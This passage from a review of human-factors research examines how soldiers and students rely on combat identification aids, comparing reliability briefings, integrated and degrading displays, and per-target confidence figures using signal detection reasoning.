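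The number of friends shot fell from 83 to 38, and then to none, mostly because of the aid's accuracy, since each "friend" signal protected the person it referred to. Knowing how accurate the aid was could only have affected how soldiers treated the friends it failed to recognise. A soldier who wrongly believed the 60 percent aid was perfect would have had every reason to shoot all 72 of them, but the soldiers shot 38. The briefing may have kept them from shooting the other 34, but so could their eyesight or ordinary caution. Finding out which would have required a comparison with soldiers who used the same aid without the briefing.

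By 2003, researchers had varied the reliability of these aids from 60 to 100 percent and had told participants the figure as part of the procedure, but they had hardly tested the effect of telling them. The studies of students and soldiers had no uninformed comparison group, and no participant could see the aid's reliability on a display while deciding about a target.

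## Telling users how often the aid is right, 2008 to 2011

In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands added a comparison group that the earlier experiments lacked, made up of people who used an imperfect aid without being told how reliable it was. They did the work for Project 15au, a Canadian defence research project that Bryant managed from 2006 to 2009.

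The project aimed to model how soldiers combine uncertain evidence about a target. Part of it examined how people use advice from a person or a machine, and what leads them to trust that advice as much as it deserves. Prototype interrogators for individual soldiers already existed, but Bryant notes that soldiers appeared to have difficulty relying on them appropriately. The researchers wanted to help soldiers use such devices better and fire on friendly forces less often.

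### The disclosure experiment

Twenty-four students played an infantry soldier in a simulation and decided which figures to shoot, both unaided and with a simulated rifle-mounted aid that showed coloured lights. A blue light meant a friendly soldier, and a red light meant the aid had not recognised a friend. Red therefore appeared for terrorists and for any friendly soldiers whose reply failed to arrive. Every student used the aid at more than one level of reliability, but only twelve were told the level, while the other twelve had to work it out. The researchers measured reliance by the shift in response bias.

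The informed students adjusted their bias to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the uninformed students did. Wang and colleagues concluded that users should know how reliable the aids are. Bryant reported that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, and turned the conclusion into a design rule that an aid should include information about the reliability of its outputs.

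An example shows why it is hard to estimate the aid's reliability from experience. Suppose a student meets 60 friends and 60 enemies, and the aid gives a red light to all the enemies. It also gives a red light to half the friends at its lower level of reliability and a quarter of them at its higher level. A red light then means an enemy in 60 of 90 cases (67 percent) at the lower level and 60 of 75 (80 percent) at the higher. To tell the two levels apart with a one-in-ten chance of error, the student would have to learn the true identity of about 70 people who got a red light. A simulation can provide that much feedback, but soldiers on patrol will hardly ever get it, so telling them how often a red light means an enemy gives them information they probably can't get from experience.

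Knowing the aid's reliability had made no such difference to students in the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, who each used a single program. The Canadian students used the aid at different reliability levels and could compare them, which may explain the different results. People may find it hard to know what to do with "75 percent" on its own but easy to see that they should rely less on an aid that has become worse. If so, part of the benefit came from learning that the aid had changed, and a message without a number might also have helped.

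### How much the information was worth

Bryant writes in summary that disclosure "led to appropriate trust in, and reliance on, the system". This claim is stronger than the comparison between the groups supports. An informed student who shifted their criterion only half as far as was best would still have done better than an uninformed student who didn't shift it at all. People usually adjust their criterion too little even when they know the odds, so the informed students may well have done the same. In the example, the best criterion for a person with a d′ of 1.5 is 0.46 lower with the better aid than with the worse one.

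Better calibrated reliance doesn't necessarily mean many fewer mistakes, either. The table continues the example, showing the expected number of mistakes among the people who get a red light if the user has a d′ of 1.5 and both kinds of error count equally.

| What the person does after a red light | Worse aid (90 red lights) | Better aid (75 red lights) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the best criterion for that aid | 18.4 | 11.4 |
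| Uses one criterion for both aids, halfway between the best two | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Ignores the light | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| Shoots every time | 30.0 | 15.0 |

Someone who doesn't know which aid is in use but follows a sensible intermediate policy makes, on average, less than half an error more than someone who knows. Disclosure mainly helps people who would otherwise treat a red light as proof of an enemy or ignore it. It would also help more if the aids' reliability levels were further apart. The number of errors disclosure prevents therefore depends on what uninformed people do, and can't be determined from a shift in response bias alone.

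In a related book chapter, Neyedli, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands examined reliability information for a simulated rifle-mounted aid and tested whether response bias was a workable measure of reliance. They noted that following an aid more often than ignoring it may be appropriate, especially if the aid does better than the person alone. In the table's example, a person who obeyed both lights would correctly identify 88 percent of the 120 targets with the better aid and 75 percent with the worse one, compared with 77 percent unaided.

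With twelve people in each group, the experiment could dependably detect only a large effect. The true difference between the group averages would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation among individuals to have an 80 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. When small experiments find a significant difference, their estimate of it tends to be too large, so the direction of this result is more dependable than its size.

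The figure that the informed students heard was also exactly right, and stayed right throughout the experiment, because the experimenters controlled how often the aid failed and how many enemies appeared. Nobody could promise soldiers a figure that stays correct, and people who adjust to a correct figure will presumably adjust to an outdated one too.

The project did not test whether soldiers would respond differently from students. Bryant had planned a field evaluation for the project's last year, to test models of identification decisions under operational conditions, but cancelled it. The evaluation needed an exercise in which researchers could control what participants encountered, and organisers were reluctant to disrupt their training. Bryant looked into one candidate, Bold Quest Plus, held at a Florida air base in July 2008. It offered no direct measurement of the relevant human performance,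 and the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part.

The project ran one simulation with 28 Canadian reservists, who had no aid. Before each block of twelve encounters they read a short description of the situation, which in some blocks warned of a general threat. After a warning they reported more hostile contacts. They did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, although that increase was only marginal. A short briefing can therefore change how soldiers judge the next dozen people they meet, though this one described the danger rather than the reliability of an aid.

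### Belief, trust and reliance

Wang and colleagues also asked students how reliable they believed the aid to be and how much they trusted it. Trust correlated with both belief and reliance, but belief did not correlate with reliance. Bryant takes this to mean that people's belief about the aid affects their trust in it, which in turn affects how much they rely on it.

The questionnaire may make the first link, between belief in the aid's reliability and trust in the aid, look stronger than it is. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a review of ways to measure people's understanding of AI systems and trust in them, lists the questionnaire's thirteen items, which Wang and colleagues took or adapted from a general scale by Jian and colleagues. Two of them are "The aid is reliable" and "The aid is dependable". A person who believes that the aid is usually right will agree with both, so belief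 and trust would correlate to some extent even if they were the same thing.

Two other items ask whether the participant can trust that blue lights indicate soldiers and that red lights indicate terrorists. A participant who understood the aid perfectly would agree completely with the first item if no enemy can produce a blue light, but only partly with the second, because some of the people with red lights are friends. Adding the marks together would make that understanding look like a lack of trust. *Metrics for Explainable AI* also notes that the paper did not report the answer format, which makes the scores harder to compare with those from other experiments.

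The lack of a correlation between belief and reliance is weak evidence too. If trust is the only link between them and correlates at 0.5 with each, belief and reliance should correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). With 24 people, a measured correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would have detected a true correlation of 0.25 only about one time in five.

Measuring reliance person by person adds more noise. If a student sees 60 enemies and 20 friends with red lights in each condition, chance will typically move that student's measured shift by about 0.25 in either direction, compared with a best shift of 0.46 in the example. And if the twelve informed students believed the figures the researchers gave them, they all held the same beliefs, so there was no variation in belief to correlate with their behaviour.

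The comparison between the two groups is better evidence about belief than any of these correlations, because the researchers told only half the students how reliable the aid was. Those students relied on the aid more appropriately, so knowing its reliability changed their behaviour, whatever the mechanism.

Another experiment in the project casts some doubt on the idea that trust drives reliance. The team varied how the user activated the aid and what form its feedback took, because simulated aids had differed from real prototypes in both respects. Bryant reports that these changes affected participants' trust but generally did not affect their reliance. The change in trust might still influence use, as Bryant suggests, but a questionnaire showing more trust in a redesigned aid would be poor evidence that people used it differently.

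The team concluded from this work that a display should show how reliable the feedback is, and that an aid the soldier triggers by hand should acknowledge that it has been triggered. Without the acknowledgement, a soldier who presses the switch and sees no blue light can't tell whether the query went unanswered or was never sent.

### Features that sometimes mislead

Soldiers also use evidence that has no reliability figure, such as a uniform or a way of walking. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, tested how people cope when such evidence becomes less dependable. Thirty laboratory staff and students sat at a fixed position in a simulated town, built from a commercial shooting game, while figures crossed their view one at a time. Friends wore green Canadian camouflage, carried a C7 rifle and walked away from the participant, while enemies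 wore olive, carried an AK-47 and walked towards them. A short pause in the walk also distinguished the two sides.

Each participant completed ten blocks of ten friends and ten enemies. In the first and last blocks, every figure had the correct features. In each of the other eight, two of the friends or two of the enemies had one feature that belonged to the other side. When two of the ten friends wore olive, for example, ten of the twelve people in olive were enemies, so a person in olive had an 83 percent chance of being an enemy. An "unknown" response from an interrogator that fails on a fifth of friends indicates the same probability. The instructions described the four features as distinguishing friends from enemies but did not include how often any of them would be wrong.

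The misleading features had little effect. Participants shot more than 80 percent of the enemies in every block and between 15 and 25 percent of the friends. Neither the share of friends they shot nor their sensitivity changed significantly from block to block. The share of enemies they shot and their response bias did vary, but by small amounts. The full analysis does not support the claim in Bryant's closing report on the project, published four months earlier, that participants shot more friends when a conspicuous feature of friends became uncertain.

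Bryant and Smith probably interpret the changes in bias backwards. They describe a sensible adjustment, in which participants became readier to shoot when some enemies looked like friends and more cautious when some friends looked like enemies. But they treat a positive c as a tendency to shoot, and the formula they print gives a positive c to people who shoot less. Their hit rates fit the formula, since three of the four blocks with a positive c had lower hit rates than the first block.

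When the pattern is read in the correct direction, a simpler explanation is that the swapped features fooled some people. Participants who spared an enemy in friendly camouflage would look more cautious in that block, and those who shot a friend in olive would look more willing to shoot. Six of the eight blocks fit this explanation. The two exceptions both involved the pause in the walk, which was the hardest feature to notice. None of the eight differed significantly in bias from the first block, so the experiment gives no good evidence that people worked out how far to discount a feature that had become less reliable.

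The experiment gave participants little reason to weigh probabilities, because when one feature was misleading, the other three were still correct and an attentive participant could identify everyone from those. A soldier with only an unanswered query and a distant silhouette has much less information to use. All participants also completed the blocks in the same order, so the effect of each swapped feature is confounded with practice and fatigue.

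### A map ten seconds out of date

In a later comparison of two aids in the same simulated town, Bryant and Smith had 24 people each use a rifle-mounted interrogator, a hand-held tracker that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots on a map, and no aid. Participants shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and the two aids did about equally well. However, the simulated interrogator never failed to recognise a friend, so no response meant that the target was an enemy. The comparison shows that people benefit from a perfect aid but leaves open what they would do with an imperfect one.

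A further experiment, with 24 more participants, made the tracker imperfect. The dots showed friends' current positions in the first and last of four blocks, and their positions ten seconds earlier in the two middle blocks. The researchers did not mention the delay before the second block, but told participants about it before the third. Real trackers at that time typically lagged by several minutes.

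The delay sharply increased the share of friends that participants shot. They shot about as many friends in the block with a warning about the delay as in the block without one (p = 0.822 for the difference). When the dots were live again in the last block, the number fell back to its starting level. Participants shot more than 90 percent of enemies throughout. Bryant and Smith found no significant change in sensitivity, probably because their test was too weak to detect one, since people who shoot more friends and the same share of enemies are telling the two apart less well.

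The design makes it hard to isolate the warning's effect. The block with the warning always came after the one without, so some participants may already have noticed that the dots trailed behind the figures and learned nothing new from the warning. Others may have formed a habit during the second block and carried it into the third. The instructions also encouraged shooting. Participants in pilot studies had been very reluctant to risk hitting a friend, so Bryant and Smith told participants in their first experiment that any enemy who got past might attack an orphanage, and they followed the same procedure in the second. Still, by the third block every participant knew that the map was out of date, whether from the researchers or from experience, and they kept shooting friends at the higher rate.

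This is a much worse result for disclosure than the one Wang and colleagues reported, and the difference may come from the kind of information users were given. A reliability level tells the user roughly how far to trust a red light. "The map is ten seconds old" describes a fault and leaves the user to work out the consequences. In ten seconds, a friend who walks at 1.5 metres a second will be 15 metres from the dot, and one who runs at four metres a second will be 40 metres away, in a direction that the dot doesn't show. A participant who sees a figure where the map has no dot has to remember that the missing dot is only weak evidence that the figure isn't a friend. No experiment in the project compared the two kinds of message directly, so this explanation is a guess. It suggests replacing each dot with a circle that covers everywhere the friend could have reached since the last update,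 so that users don't have to work out the distance themselves.

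## Drawing reliability into the display, 2009 to 2011

A reliability briefing like the one Wang and colleagues gave their informed students goes out of date as field conditions change, but a display could show an updated reliability estimate while the soldier is deciding. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared ways of displaying that estimate.

### Four displays with the same information

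According to Bryant, the Canadian project had proposed three designs. One was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. The other two showed reliability as a proportion, either continuously or in separate segments like the bars of a battery symbol. The researchers tested only the degrading graphic and the continuous proportion.

*Beyond Identity* showed reliability either as a continuous proportion, using a pie chart, or as a degrading graphic, using a "random mesh" of scattered coloured dots that grew sparser as reliability fell. Each display had an integrated version, in which the colour of the pie or mesh showed the target's identity and its fill showed the reliability, and a separated version, in which a separate identification signal appeared alongside the pie or mesh.

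In the first experiment, participants used these displays while deciding which figures to shoot in simulated combat. The researchers measured sensitivity and response bias. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated displays than with the separated ones, and had higher sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie chart. In the second experiment, participants saw still scenes from the simulation, each shown briefly, and the mesh improved sensitivity only when the aid was less reliable.

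Bryant gave the same two results in the project's closing report, written two years before the paper came out. The degrading graphic raised sensitivity, and the integrated format improved reliance, which agrees with the first experiment. The closing report doesn't mention that the mesh's advantage was confined to lower reliability levels, so anyone who reads only it will expect too much from the mesh when the aid is nearly always right.

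Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson recommended the two features that performed best, an integrated format and a mesh. Because all four displays they compared showed the aid's reliability, the comparison doesn't measure how much any of them would add to a spoken briefing, which had already improved reliance in the disclosure experiment. The mesh also differed from the pie in several ways, including texture and overall brightness, and the experiments don't show which of these mattered. A later experiment that varied the format of an aid's cue found no difference between formats, so the ranking of the four displays may not hold for other aids and tasks.

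### Why placement changed reliance

The case for integration is based on the proximity compatibility principle, a rule of display design that Wickens and Carswell set out in 1995. If a task requires people to combine two pieces of information, a display should put them close together or make them features of one object. Separating them can be better when people need to read one alone, as a technician might with the reliability figure when checking whether an interrogator is working properly. A soldier who sees a red signal needs the reliability information to interpret it, so the principle supports using a single symbol.

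Time is part of the reason. Excluding the query, the soldiers on Kogler's rifle range spent only about 1.4 seconds on each enemy before firing. Looking at a second symbol and back might take half a second, about a third of that time. Users in a hurry can skip a separate reliability symbol because the red signal seems complete without it, but they can't easily see the colour of a sparse mesh without also seeing that it is sparse.

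Ignoring the reliability graphic matters most when reliability varies widely. Suppose a soldier sees 100 red signals in an area where 55 percent of them mean an enemy, and 100 more in an area where 90 percent do. For a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the best criterion is −0.13 in the first area and −1.46 in the second. A soldier who uses the best criterion in each area makes about 31 mistakes over the 200 targets, compared with about 37 for one who ignores the graphic and uses the best single criterion for both areas. The difference is much larger than in the earlier example, where the two aids were closer in reliability.

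If a user of a separated display checks the reliability for only some targets, their response bias, averaged over many targets, will adjust only partly to changes in reliability. It will look as though the user distrusted or underestimated the figure, but they may often not have looked at it. Questionnaires about trust would probably miss this, since someone can trust a reliability graphic completely and still not have time to look at it.

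A sparser, dimmer mesh makes the red signal less noticeable, which could also explain why the integrated display worked. Participants may have responded less strongly to a faint red patch because it was faint, without considering probabilities. Their bias would still have moved in the right direction. This may be good enough for an interrogator, but such users would follow a faded symbol just as readily if the fading were set incorrectly.

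### Why the mesh changed sensitivity

The placement of reliability information affects whether users consider it when deciding, and response bias measures that fairly directly. Sensitivity depends more on the information users get from the target, such as its clothing, weapon and movement. A reliability graphic contains none of that information, so it is less obvious why changing its shape should help users tell friends from enemies.

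The most likely explanation is that the mesh is quicker to read. To use a pie chart, a person has to judge an angle or an area and convert it into a rough proportion, such as two-thirds. A dense mesh simply looks more solid than a sparse one. If reading the mesh takes less time and effort, the user has more of both for identifying the target.

A steadier criterion could produce the same result. Signal detection theory assumes that a person keeps the same criterion from one target to the next. If the criterion varies because the person reads the pie chart a little differently each time, measured sensitivity falls. With a true d′ of 1.5 and a criterion that varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured d′ would be 1.5 / √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.34. A graphic that people read more consistently would therefore raise measured sensitivity even if they saw the targets no better.

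Pooling the results can also raise measured sensitivity. In the example with the two areas, the soldier who adjusts fully has a d′ of 1.5 in each area, but pooling all 200 targets gives about 1.8. The soldier is using the reliability as extra evidence, which looks like better eyesight in the pooled data. Pooling can't explain an advantage found at particular reliability levels, as in the second experiment, because everyone at one level has the same extra evidence.

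The second experiment is compatible with the idea that the mesh saves attention. When a red signal nearly always means an enemy, the target's appearance rarely changes the best decision, so users have little reason to study it. Appearance matters much more when many red signals are friends, and any time saved on reading the graphic is then more useful. Another possible explanation is that a real difference in sensitivity is harder to detect when reliability is high, because people who shoot at almost every red signal make very few decisions that reveal how well they can tell targets apart.

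### Symbols that fade with doubt

The degrading graphic had a precedent in work on radar displays. Finger and Bisantz, in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), used degraded or blended icons to show how uncertain it was whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly. They first tested whether people could read such icons, and found that participants could sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each designed to represent different levels of uncertainty.

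Finger and Bisantz then used three of the sets in a second study, in which participants had to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. The screen showed degraded icons with numerical probabilities, ordinary icons with the probabilities, or degraded icons alone. Participants who had only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

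The comparison with the first version is more surprising. Those participants had the same degraded icons plus the exact probability, and the extra information didn't help them. They may have spent time reading numbers that added little to the icon. The result shows that people can do this kind of identification from a picture of the uncertainty alone, though numbers might still help in a slower task with fewer contacts, where there is more time to read them.

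These icons showed confidence information, with a separate estimate for each contact, whereas the Canadian displays showed the reliability of the aid. Both kinds of information are about equally hard to draw, but when a screen is full of contacts with different probabilities, people have more to read and more reason to want a symbol they can take in at a glance.

Bisantz, Cao and colleagues applied the idea to a faster task in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (2011). Participants played a missile-defence game in which they decided whether to destroy moving objects that might be missiles heading for a city. The task differed from telling friendly soldiers from enemies, but it involved a similar decision about whether to fire at something of uncertain identity. The researchers showed uncertainty through the transparency of the icons, with or without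 a numerical probability. In one condition, participants could choose among the representations.

Bisantz and colleagues found that participants performed best when they could switch between representations. Adding the exact probability as a number made little difference, as in the radar study nine years earlier. The advantage of switching suggests that no single representation suited every moment of the game. However, switching takes a free hand and a few seconds, which a soldier aiming a rifle may not have.

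When participants in the game could see the probabilities, as pictures or as numbers, they fired at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Acting earlier on weaker evidence is sensible if letting a missile through is disastrous and destroying a harmless object does little harm. For a soldier who may be looking at a friend, the same shift would mean more friends shot, so designers can't assume that displaying uncertainty will make people hold fire.

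### Is a rough ranking enough?

The sorting task in the 2002 work shows only that people can put faded icons in the right order. In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on the probability that the target is an enemy, and ranking icons by certainty doesn't provide that probability. A designer who wanted soldiers to use the formula would display the probability as a number.

A soldier needs only a rough estimate of the predictive value. The better interrogator in the earlier example returns "unknown" for 60 targets, 50 of them enemies. A soldier with a d′ of 1.5 who knows the true predictive value, 83 percent, makes about 8.0 mistakes on these targets. Misreading the graphic as 75 percent raises that to 8.4, and misreading it as 90 percent raises it to 8.3. Most people could presumably read a mesh or a faded icon about that accurately after some practice, and the small increase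 in mistakes could easily be worth accepting in exchange for another half second looking at the target.

A soldier who knew only the order of the symbols could do much worse. Someone who read a half-faded symbol as a 50 percent probability when the designer meant 83 percent would make about 14 mistakes, which is no better than ignoring the aid. A rough ranking is therefore enough only if users also know roughly what probability each symbol stands for.

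*Displaying uncertainty* (2005), by Bisantz and colleagues, gives some evidence that people can learn or guess the probability a picture is meant to convey. In its fourth experiment, participants produced "membership functions" for three display formats. A membership function is a curve that shows how well each possible value fits a given expression, so "likely" might fit 75 percent very well and 40 percent hardly at all. The curves were very similar across formats and participants, and their shapes were closely related to what the designers had intended. People seem to have taken about the same probabilities from the pictures as from other expressions.

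The other experiments in *Displaying uncertainty* found few performance differences due to format, but more specific information improved performance. This limits the case for rough graphics. A mesh with only two densities would discard information that people can use, though one with enough distinguishable steps might lose very little compared with a number. The segmented display that the Canadian team proposed but didn't test would have been a useful comparison, since users can count segments instead of estimating a density.

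Graphics are weakest near the ends of the scale. A symbol that is 95 percent solid looks almost the same as one that is 99 percent solid, but if these are the chances that a target is friendly, the first target is about five times as likely to be an enemy. Where one kind of error is far worse than the other, that difference can change the decision to fire, and a word or number would convey it better.

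Fading the "friend" symbol to show doubt is risky when the aid is a classifier, because the symbol becomes easiest to overlook on friends identified with low confidence. These friends may need it most, since whatever made them hard for the classifier to identify may also make them hard for the soldier to identify. An interrogator largely avoids this problem because its "friend" signal is nearly always right, so the symbol can stay solid. For a classifier, a designer could fade the inside of the symbol and keep a bright outline.

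A graphical display can also leave unclear what quantity it represents. A pie chart filled to 60 percent would have been just as easy to misunderstand as the spoken figure on Kogler's range. Fading can also be ambiguous because designers use it for other purposes. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, reproduce a display for unmanned vehicles in which an icon's size and opacity represent the vehicle's time to target and its capabilities. An operator who moved between that screen and one with faded radar contacts could mistake a doubtful identification for a poorly equipped vehicle.

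### From the display to the decision

Hollands and Neyedli's chapter "A Reliance Model for Automated Combat Identification Systems: Implications for Trust in Automation" appeared in *Trust in Military Teams* (2011). By then, the Canadian experiments had made such a model possible but also more complicated.

The format experiments don't fully fit Bryant's sequence from belief to trust to reliance. The integrated and separated displays contained the same reliability information, so anyone who read both should have formed the same belief from either, but reliance differed between them. One possible explanation is that the sequence lacks a step between having the information and using it, in which the user must notice the reliability when making a decision and combine it with the signal. Another is that people with the separated display looked at the reliability too rarely to form an accurate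 belief. Asking participants after each block how often a red signal had meant an enemy would help distinguish these explanations. If users of both formats gave the same accurate answer but relied on the aid differently, belief couldn't explain the difference.

A better briefing or more feedback might improve reliance if the problem is what people believe, but redrawing the display is the better remedy if the problem is combining two symbols under time pressure. A designer could then improve reliance without changing anyone's trust in the aid.

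Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, cite the format experiments to support simplified, integrated graphics for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems. They worry that explaining what a machine is doing gives the operator more to read, and they hope that integration will limit the extra work. Supervising these systems is a different task from deciding whether to shoot one figure, and better reliance on a rifle-mounted aid is only indirect evidence that integrated graphics would reduce a supervisor's workload.

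An integrated display makes it more important that the displayed reliability is correct. In the earlier example, the display still shows 83 percent in an area where the true figure is 36 percent. A soldier with a d′ of 1.5 who adjusts perfectly to the displayed figure makes about 12 mistakes among the 28 "unknown" targets and shoots 11 of the 18 friends. A soldier with the same d′ who ignores the graphic and judges by eye with a criterion of zero makes about six mistakes and shoots four friends.

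## Showing confidence for each target, 2006 to 2014

The Canadian displays showed the same graphic for two figures that received the same red signal, even if one stood in the open and the other was half hidden behind a wall. A classifier can give each figure a separate confidence level.

This extra detail helps only if the identifications with higher figures are correct more often. An aid is well calibrated if 80 percent of the identifications it labels 80 percent are correct, and likewise for every other figure. This describes the aid, and a user's reliance can be poorly calibrated even when the aid's figures are perfect. Calibration alone is not enough. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time and displays 75 percent for every target is well calibrated, but its display adds nothing to a briefing on its overall reliability. The user also has to notice the figure and let it change the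 decision.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 100 targets "enemy" and 75 of them are enemies. Fifty of the targets are clear cases, and 45 of those are enemies. The other 50 are doubtful cases, and 30 of those are enemies. A well-calibrated classifier displays 90 percent for the clear cases and 60 percent for the doubtful ones. An overconfident classifier gives the same labels and sorts the targets into the same two groups, but displays 99 and 90 percent.

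The table gives the expected mistakes of a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 who believes the displayed figure, uses the best criterion for that figure and weighs both kinds of error equally.

| What the soldier goes by | Enemies spared | Friends shot | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyesight only, criterion of zero | 17.0 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| 75% for every target | 5.2 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| 90% or 60% (well calibrated) | 5.2 | 10.1 | 15.3 |
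| 99% or 90% (overconfident) | 0.4 | 20.2 | 20.6 |

Compared with a single accurate figure, the well-calibrated display prevents about two mistakes, both shots at friends. The overconfident display adds three mistakes and doubles the number of friends shot relative to the well-calibrated one. Most of the harm occurs among the doubtful targets, for which the soldier sees 90 percent and shoots 15 of the 20 friends. Even a cautious soldier, who considers shooting a friend four times as bad as sparing an enemy, would shoot about 13 friends with the overconfident display, compared with about four with the well-calibrated one.

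This overconfident classifier is easy to repair because it correctly separates clear cases from doubtful ones. An engineer who tested it on known targets could relabel its 99 percent as 90 percent and its 90 percent as 60 percent. If it had displayed 99 percent for all 100 targets, the engineer could only have relabelled them all as 75 percent.

A classifier can also become overconfident without any change to its software. Its confidence figures for "enemy", like the predictive value of "unknown", depend on the share of enemies in the area. They become too high when the classifier moves to an area with a smaller share of enemies than the one where engineers calibrated it.

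### Pilots and an icing aid

The idea of grading a warning by its likelihood came from research on alarms in the 1980s, but later work on confidence displays usually cites a flight experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, gives the overall reliability as 70 percent and the changing confidence levels as 89, 50 and 25 percent.

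The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is good evidence that the confidence information itself helped, because the other group had the same kind of aid and also knew something about its reliability. Part of the benefit might not carry over to shooting, because the pilots who saw the aid's confidence were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working, and a soldier who has fired at a friend can't reverse the shot.

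Many of the pilots simply rejected all low-confidence advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) treats this as a problem, since some of the advice was correct. But if low-confidence advice is right one time in four and there is only one alternative, a pilot with no other evidence should reject it every time. Doing so is wasteful only when the pilot has other evidence that could identify the correct advice.

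A figure of 25 percent is also odd because an aid that chooses between two answers and is only 25 percent confident in its choice should have chosen the other one. Such a low figure makes sense if there are several possible answers, or if it always refers to the same statement, such as "an enemy is present". Spain's experiment used a fixed statement like this, which seems to have confused people.

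### Students, radar images and a confidence bar

Spain tested 115 students at Old Dominion University in Virginia on a simulated military task. The students looked at radar images of scattered objects, such as tanks, soldiers and trees, and decided whether any of them was an enemy. Enemies faced left and friends faced right. Each image disappeared after one second, and an automated aid displayed a message that a target could be present, with a bar and a number showing its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 percent. It gave no advice for a quarter of the images. The students answered, rated their trust in the diagnosis from one to five, and learned whether they had been right. They gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for a mistake.

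The aid was well calibrated by design. An enemy was present in 75 percent of the images it rated 75 percent, 50 percent of those it rated 50 percent and 25 percent of those it rated 25 percent. Each student judged 96 fairly clear images and 96 noisier ones. Half the aided students read that the aid was an expert system that US forces were using in the Middle East. The others read that it was a novice system from a small technical college and fell short of military standards. The aid performed identically for both groups. Spain excluded nine students who had given the same answer throughout, leaving 80 with the aid and 26 in a control group without it.

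The displayed confidence changed people's decisions. Aided students reported an enemy in 36 percent of the images with a 25 percent rating, 54 percent of those with a 50 percent rating and 75 percent of those with a 75 percent rating. The control group reported an enemy in about half of the images in each matching set, so the shift came from the display and not from the images.

Spain treated these rates as close to ideal, on the assumption that people should report an enemy in 75 percent of cases when the aid is 75 percent confident. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it lowers accuracy. A student who learned nothing from the images and reported an enemy in a random 75 percent of them would be right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75 percent for a student who always reported an enemy. When the images were noisy and the supposedly expert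 aid was 75 percent confident, students reported an enemy 82 percent of the time. Spain called this over-compliance, but it was closer to the best policy than 75 percent would have been.

The scores suggest that the students used the aid far too little. They started each set of 96 images with 100 points, and those with the aid finished with an average of 127 for the clearer images and 109 for the noisier ones. A student who ignored the images and answered "yes" when the aid showed 75 percent, "no" when it showed 25 percent and guessed the rest would have scored 124 on average, 15 points more than the students averaged with the noisier images. With the clearer images, the best combination of eyesight and aid would have earned about 136.

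### When the aid was confident and wrong

Aided students' false alarms rose with the aid's confidence. They reported an enemy in 36 percent of the images that had none when the aid gave its lowest confidence rating, 48 percent at the middle rating and 63 percent at the highest. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss report a more extreme result for 41 students who did the same task. When the images were noisy and the aid's confidence was 75 percent, these students reported an enemy in 81 percent of the images that had none, compared with 57 percent when the aid gave no advice. The 41 students may be some of the 115, so the two reports may not be independent evidence.

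The extra false alarms, which both reports describe as a drawback of displaying confidence, made sense under the scoring rules. When three images in four contain an enemy and both kinds of mistake lose a point, someone who can hardly see the target should say "enemy" almost every time, and will be wrong about nearly all the images without one. If a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss, the best policy for a student with a d′ of 0.3, about the average in Spain's experiment, would produce false alarms in only about 13 percent of the images without an enemy. A rate of 63 percent would then be severe misuse. The students had no reason to be so careful, so the experiment doesn't show whether soldiers would follow a confident aid as readily.

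Some students also seem to have trusted the aid less after seeing its errors, although it made no more of them than its ratings implied. When the images were clearer and the aid's confidence was 75 percent, students reported an enemy about three-quarters of the time in the first two-thirds of the session, but only 63 percent of the time in the last third. By then they had seen a quarter of these messages, the aid's most confident, turn out to be wrong.

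### What people took a low figure to mean

Average trust was 3.07 out of five when the aid was 75 percent confident, 2.57 at 50 percent and 2.49 at 25 percent. The last two did not differ significantly. Many students wrote that they had relied on the aid only at 75 percent because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels. But only the 50 percent rating gave no information. A 25 percent chance of an enemy means odds of 3 to 1 against one, which is as useful as odds of 3 to 1 in favour.

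The students' decisions show the same neglect in a milder form. At 75 percent confidence, they reported an enemy 75 percent of the time, but at 25 percent confidence they still reported one 36 percent of the time. Spain suggests that they took the figure as a measure of how well the aid worked, although it described the image.

The trust ratings are less informative than they look because the question was ambiguous. The diagnosis was always that a target could be present, so a student who understood that 25 percent meant "probably no enemy" might reasonably have answered that they did not trust the diagnosis.

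Spain proposed displaying "75 percent confident that no target is present" instead of the 25 percent message, but warned that people also handle negative statements badly. A display could also replace the low number with an instruction. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB (2025) illustrate a submarine surveillance display in which a confidence warning across the periscope picture indicates that the operator needs to help the classifier. The operator then knows what to do, but not that an enemy is unlikely.

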